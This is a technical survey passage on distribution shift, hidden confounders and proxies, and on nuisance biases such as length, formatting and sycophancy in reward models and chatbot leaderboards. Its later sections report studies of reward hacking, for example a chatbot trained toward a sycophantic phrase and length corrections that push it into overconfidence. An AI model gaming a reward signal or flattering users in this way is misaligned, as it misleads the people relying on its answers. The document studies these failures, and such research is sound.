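Several hidden factors can be treated as one factor with many values. Five yes-or-no factors have 32 combinations, so the bridge method would need 32 hospitals and a proxy with 32 categories. Several proxies can together supply these categories, but only if they distinguish all the combinations. Region and postcode, for example, may together reveal little more about the hidden factors than region alone.

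Proxies may not distinguish all the hidden values. Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026), in *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, group hidden values that produce the same proxy distribution. For example, if a proxy responds to smoking but not to an immune disorder, the four combinations of smoking and disorder status form only two classes. They prove that the predictor for the new hospital is still identifiable if the training hospitals mix these classes in sufficiently different ways.

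The result relies on an assumption called compatibility, which cannot be tested directly. It requires that whatever matters for the outcome show up as a difference between classes. Suppose the immune disorder raises the risk of pneumonia and is much more common in the new hospital. The proxy does not reflect this change, so a prediction based on the proxy stays too low.

In Rahiminasab and colleagues' simplest simulation, under the strongest shift, their method had a mean squared error of 0.40. Tsai and colleagues' method had an error of 1.09, worse than the 0.73 from ordinary training with a few labels from the new environment, so using an imperfect proxy can give worse predictions than using none. Rahiminasab and colleagues' method also adapts to a few labels from the new environment, so better use of the proxy may not explain the whole gain. They generated the hidden factor, the proxy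 and the outcome in all five of their datasets, so none of the experiments tests compatibility on real data.

### Should a model be invariant to a hidden cause?

If a hidden factor influences the target, a single invariant predictor may be the wrong goal. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* points out that even the relation between the target and its observed causes can change when a shift affects an unobserved cause. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, argue that a model should then learn relations specific to each environment. In one of their simulations, the outcome rises with X within every environment but falls with X in the pooled data. IRM and group DRO also learned the wrong direction. Adding summary statistics of X for each environment, such as its mean, corrected the error.

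Reddy and colleagues also compared methods on real tabular data on income, health and education. In new environments, a standard method based on decision trees averaged 77.0% accuracy, compared with 72.3% for group DRO and 64.9% for IRM. When the tree method used only variables conservatively judged to cause the target, its accuracy fell to 69.9%. Adding variables that arguably cause the target raised it to 76.7%, almost the same as with all the variables. These figures average over randomly chosen settings, which puts IRM at a disadvantage because its results depend heavily on the penalty strength. Reddy and colleagues attribute the pattern to hidden factors because every kind of shift they measured was present, but other changes between environments could produce the same shifts. They conclude that no finite set of proxies fully removes the ambiguity.

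Another response is to report the uncertainty. *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* (García Meixide and Ríos Insua, 2025) develops a Bayesian version of an earlier method that did not always have a unique answer. The Bayesian version gives a distribution of predictions for a new environment, and in simulations its intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. But where the data do not determine the answer, such intervals depend on the prior assumptions however large the sample is.

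### Fairness for an attribute that nobody collected

A hospital that never recorded its patients' ethnicity cannot conclude that its model ignores ethnicity. The model may infer it from the image, as networks infer sex and age. Without further assumptions, the overall error rate gives only a weak guarantee:

share of a group's sick patients that the model misses ≤ overall share missed / the group's share of all sick patients.

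If a model misses 20% of sick patients and an unrecorded group makes up 30% of the sick patients, the model may miss anywhere from none to 67% of the sick patients in that group. If the group makes up 20% or less, the range is 0 to 100%. Passing a test of separation for sex does not narrow these ranges, because the same calculation applies to women and to men separately.

Training on several hospitals does not solve the problem either. If poorer patients arrive with more advanced disease everywhere, signs of poverty predict the diagnosis equally well in every hospital, and a method that looks for stable correlations will keep those signs. ZIN likewise keeps any shortcut that no division of its data exposes. Similarly, Alavi's certificate for tested edits covers only changes that someone thought to make.

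A proxy can help estimate a disparity, but only with assumptions about the proxy itself. Suppose that the unrecorded group makes up 70% of the sick patients from one region and 20% from another, and that the model misses 24% of the sick patients in the first region and 14% in the second. If region matters only through group membership, the model misses 30% of the sick patients in the group and 10% of the others. But if the first region has older scanners, the same regional figures can arise even when the model misses both groups at the same rate within each region. The hospital would also need to know the 70% and 20% figures, which requires someone to have recorded the attribute.

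Asking a sample of patients about the unrecorded factor would tell us more than any of these methods. By the earlier calculation, about 250 sick patients from each group are enough to estimate the detection rate fairly precisely, if those who agree to answer are typical of their group.

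## Do several nuisance factors cause the same trouble when language models are graded?

A hospital can sometimes confirm a diagnosis with a biopsy. No such test exists for the quality of most chatbot answers, so developers show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. A reward model is a network that learns from these comparisons to give any answer a score. Developers then train a chatbot to write answers that score highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Leaderboards use the same kind of comparison to rank finished chatbots. Both usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model,

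P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

For a reward model, r is the score of an answer, and for a leaderboard it is the strength of a chatbot. Both numbers are supposed to measure quality, but they also depend on length, formatting, agreement with the user (sycophancy) and the order of the answers.

### The text causes the judgement

In the X-ray task, the disease causes the image, so the target causes the input. When language models are graded, a person reads the answer and then votes, so the input causes the target, and joint separation is no longer valid for every kind of factor. The right constraint depends on why the factor correlates with the vote, as with the ink and the camera.

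With text, a nuisance factor can also cause the label, which the earlier graphs excluded. Neither sex nor scanner type causes pneumonia, but a voter may prefer an answer because it is long. Length then predicts votes wherever people vote. Suppose voters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. A grader that uses length can predict 60% of these votes, while one that ignores length can predict only 50%. We would still want the grader that ignores length, because votes are a biased record of the quality we want to measure. Accuracy on new votes therefore can't show whether a correction has worked.

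Core features are also harder to separate from nuisance factors when language models are graded, because an explanation can rarely become more complete without becoming longer. The proof that separation implies risk invariance assumes that the cases within each group stay the same, but a chatbot trained on a reward model starts to write new kinds of answers.

Nuisance factors are easier to vary in text than in medical images. An evaluator can swap the order of two answers or ask a language model to shorten one, but can't X-ray the same patient as both a man and a woman. Checking each factor separately is still not enough. A grader can pass a check for length and another for formatting, yet score long answers higher when they are formatted and short answers higher when they are plain.

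### Penalizing dependence on the factors

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, aim for counterfactual invariance by adding the MMD penalty to reward-model training. They sort answers into bins by the nuisance factor, such as ranges of length, and minimize

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) + λ · Σ MMD(rewards in bin m, rewards in bin m′),

where the sum runs over all pairs of bins. Their causal graph has an arrow from the factor to the vote and implies that the reward should be independent of the factor outright. They also tried a conditional version, which compares chosen answers only with chosen ones and rejected answers only with rejected ones.

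For sycophancy, the experimenters added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the chosen answer with 80% probability and to the rejected one with 20%. After ordinary training, the chatbot used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 93% of test questions. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 63% and the conditional one to 20%. The earlier table of constraints predicts this result. The experimenters placed the phrase according to which answer was chosen, so the target caused the factor, as with the ink, and only the conditional constraint is valid. However, the user in these prompts always suggests the correct answer, so the phrase is true and the experiment measures a verbal habit rather than a willingness to endorse mistakes.

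Wang and colleagues used separate datasets for sycophancy and length, which leaves open whether a penalty on one affects the other. But their discrimination test covers several factors at once. They sorted texts into 60 demographic categories, which gives 1,770 pairs, and measured how much a person's gender, race and age influenced the chatbot's decisions. The table shows the results for the implicit discrimination questions, where lower is better.

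| Attribute | Ordinary reward model | Unconditional penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.181 | 0.070 | 0.264 |
| Race | 0.230 | 0.213 | 0.181 |
| Age | 0.261 | 0.036 | 0.060 |

The conditional penalty lowered the average influence of the three factors from 0.224 to 0.168, but the influence of gender increased. The average alone would not have shown this increase, though we can't rule out chance without error estimates.

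### Training on edited answers

A penalty requires a list of nuisance factors. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) try to avoid needing that list in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. Their method, called Crome, uses a language model to list the qualities that should matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and then to rewrite answers so that one of these qualities is better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

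Crome discourages the use of everything else by pairing two answers with an unrelated question. If a long and a short answer about volcanoes both appear under a question about taxes, neither is useful, so the training label is a tie. The reward model is penalized for preferring either one, however they differ in length, tone or layout. This trains it not to reward length when an answer is irrelevant. It could still learn to reward length in relevant answers, because nothing forces a network to treat the two situations alike.

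In one experiment, an open-weight model made the edits. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons, was 80.6% for ordinary training, 82.5% for an earlier augmentation method and 85.2% for Crome. On reWordBench, which alters the texts without changing their meaning, the scores were 60.0%, 64.7% and 67.9%. The alterations therefore lowered accuracy by about 21 points for ordinary training, 18 for the earlier method and 17 for Crome. Most of Crome's lead over the earlier method comes from better overall accuracy, and only a little comes from greater invariance.

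Srivastava and colleagues also prove, for an idealized model, that the error in the learned reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of nuisance attributes. The proof assumes that changing a real quality never changes a nuisance attribute. Length violates this assumption. They give the example of length changing with clarity as a reason for using unrelated questions.

### Measuring one factor by rewriting twice

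Edited answers can also show what a finished reward model responds to. If we ask a language model to change one attribute, it tends to change others as well, for example by correcting typos. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice. They change the attribute, change it back, and compare the two rewrites:

effect = average of [R(rewrite with the attribute) − R(rewrite without it)].

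Their test case measured whether starting with a vowel, which should not matter, affects a film review's score. They added typos only to reviews that start with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6 and a rewrite starting with a consonant scored −5.6, so the vowel appears to lower the score by 2 points. A second rewrite restored the vowel but also scored −5.6, because both rewrites had removed the typos. Comparing the two rewrites therefore gives an estimated effect of zero.

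The method is unbiased if the unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their effect on the reward is additive with the attribute's effect. An interaction between factors violates the second condition.

Reber and colleagues found that comparing long and short answers without rewriting them greatly exaggerated the effect of length on several leading reward models. They also examined a reward model whose developers had tried to remove several of an earlier model's biases, including length bias. Length bias fell less than it first appeared to, and the new model may have begun to penalize complexity.

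### Does correcting for length strengthen another bias?

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to maximize a reward model's score minus a length penalty, using four random seeds for each penalty strength.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
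| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence for correctness | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, and sycophancy did not change by more than the statistical error. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

Their explanation starts from the formula for the best chatbot under the usual training objective, which keeps the chatbot close to a reference model:

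π(answer) ∝ π_ref(answer) · exp(R(answer) / β).

Suppose the reward is 1 × length + 0.5 × confidence, both factors are normally distributed with variance 1, and β = 1. Training then shifts each factor's average by that factor's weight plus the other factor's weight times the correlation between the two in the reference model's answers. This correlation may well be negative, since cautious answers need more words. The table shows the shifts before and after we remove length from the reward.

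| Correlation | Length: before | Length: after | Confidence: before | Confidence: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| 0 | +1.0 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Removing the reward for length increases the effect of confidence, even though the reward model's weight on confidence stays at 0.5. The reward for length had been offsetting that weight by favouring cautious answers. The second factor in Alavi's voting model gains influence in the same way.

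The two rows use the same reward model, so any test of its scores on a fixed set of answers gives the same result for both. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that a successful correction, a shift to another bias and an overcorrection can look identical in every such test, even if we know each answer's true quality. Telling them apart requires training on both the original and the corrected reward, then comparing the resulting answers on true quality and every other nuisance factor. Even then, the conclusion covers only the factors that were checked. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere.

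They also re-tested a published correction that adjusts scores by fitting a curve to reward against length. Across all answers pooled, it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But reward models are used to compare answers to the same question, and in those comparisons the four strongest models all scored shorter answers higher after the correction. For three of them, this new bias was larger than the original one.

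The training experiment may have a simpler explanation. Phrases such as "I'm not certain, but" take up space, so a chatbot forced to be brief may drop them whether or not the reward model gives confident answers higher scores. The practical result would be the same, but it would come directly from shortening the answers rather than from finding another way to raise the score. The experiment also used only one small chatbot and one reward model. Which bias grows may depend on the data. In 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, answers that endorsed the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty could in principle encourage sycophancy too.

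Several recent methods correct for more than one factor. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects for five style features, including length, paragraph breaks and exclamation marks. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the reward model's representation into a part that should affect the score and a part that should not, and evaluates the method on length and sycophancy. *BiasReducer* (2026) collects a test set of human votes in which the losing answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the winner and at least as heavily formatted. A grader that always chose the shorter answer would score 100% on this set, so the set alone can't detect overcorrection.

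### Shortcuts in the prompt

Researchers often use a language model as the judge. Srivastava and colleagues, for instance, had GPT-4 choose the better of two answers. The judge's prompt contains the question, the answers and sometimes a few graded examples, and the judge can pick up shortcuts from any of these.

Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, divide shortcuts into two groups. Instinctive shortcuts are preferences a model already has, such as favouring the first or last option or a common word as the answer. Acquired shortcuts come from the examples in the prompt. If the examples that mention cities happen to be negative, the model may call a new text negative because it names a city. Writing style, negation words and the position of a key passage can have the same effect. An existing preference can also make it easier for the model to pick up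 a matching pattern from the examples.

Reordering the examples alone could move performance from near the best known results to guessing. Larger models were often more prone to shortcuts, perhaps because they learn more from the examples, including the misleading patterns. These findings come from models available by 2024, so the effects may differ in size today. For a judge, the order of the answers is the easiest factor to handle, because one can run each comparison in both orders and average the results, but there is no equally clean fix for length or tone.

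### Style control on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced an adjustment for four features of style: length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. It adds them to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ1·z1 + γ2·z2 + γ3·z3 + γ4·z4).

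β is the strength of a chatbot, and each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, computed as (feature_A − feature_B) / (feature_A + feature_B) and then normalized by LMSYS. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so before normalization, answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. A logistic regression on all the votes estimates the strengths and the style coefficients together, so β describes how a chatbot would do against an opponent with the same style.

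| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Between equally strong chatbots, an answer that is longer by one standard deviation wins 56% of votes, while an answer with one standard deviation more lists wins only 51%. These figures assume that a normalized difference of 1 means one standard deviation, as is usual. When LMSYS left length out of the model, the coefficient for lists more than tripled, presumably because answers with lists tend to be long. An analyst who recorded only formatting would therefore have greatly overestimated its importance.

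The ranking in August 2024 moved as follows. Chatbots can share a rank.

| Chatbot | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The effects of the separate controls are not additive. Controlling for length raised Claude 3 Opus two places and controlling for formatting raised it eight, but controlling for both raised it only six.

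In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and five categories of tone to the regression. A very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.029 and a neutral one −0.026, while emojis made almost no difference. When length and formatting were left out, the coefficients for tone rose to 0.042 and −0.046, so part of the apparent effect of tone came from length and formatting. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the regression has included two more terms since May 2026 for votes that interrupt an ordinary chat. One corrects for a preference for the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage of chatbots from the same company as the one the user had been talking to.

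The regression assumes that each feature's effect doesn't depend on the question or on the other features. Neither assumption seems quite true. Answers with a very negative tone beat merely negative ones 65% of the time, which Arena's *sentiment control* attributes to users who ask the chatbot to make fun of them. In August 2025 Arena stopped applying style control by default to its ranking of search tools, because style had different effects there.

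### Is length part of what makes an answer good?

The main objection to these corrections is that an answer may be longer because it is better. LMSYS raises this objection itself, giving the example of a chatbot that explains its reasoning step by step, which makes the answer longer and may also make it more accurate.

The regression estimates the length coefficient largely from how votes between the same chatbots change when one answer is unusually long. If unusually long answers are also unusually thorough, the regression cannot separate the two effects, and it attributes some of the effect of thoroughness to length. The adjusted ranking then underestimates the strength of a chatbot that is regularly thorough. In that case length is a bad control, because it lies on a path from the chatbot's ability to the vote.

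*One Bias After Another* (2026) accepts that length bias is more than a spurious correlation and that existing corrections often go too far. It argues that a reward model need not be neutral about length in general, but should give no extra reward for length when correctness is held fixed. Researchers can test this in mathematics by shortening or padding a solution without changing whether it is correct. If a reward model scores a long wrong solution above a short correct one because of its length, thoroughness cannot justify the higher score.

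This works well for questions with a checkable solution, but not for style control, which holds length fixed without accounting for whether either answer was correct. LMSYS planned randomized trials of length and formatting, which would show how much each affects votes. Someone would still have to judge whether the added text was useful to decide how much of that influence is deserved.
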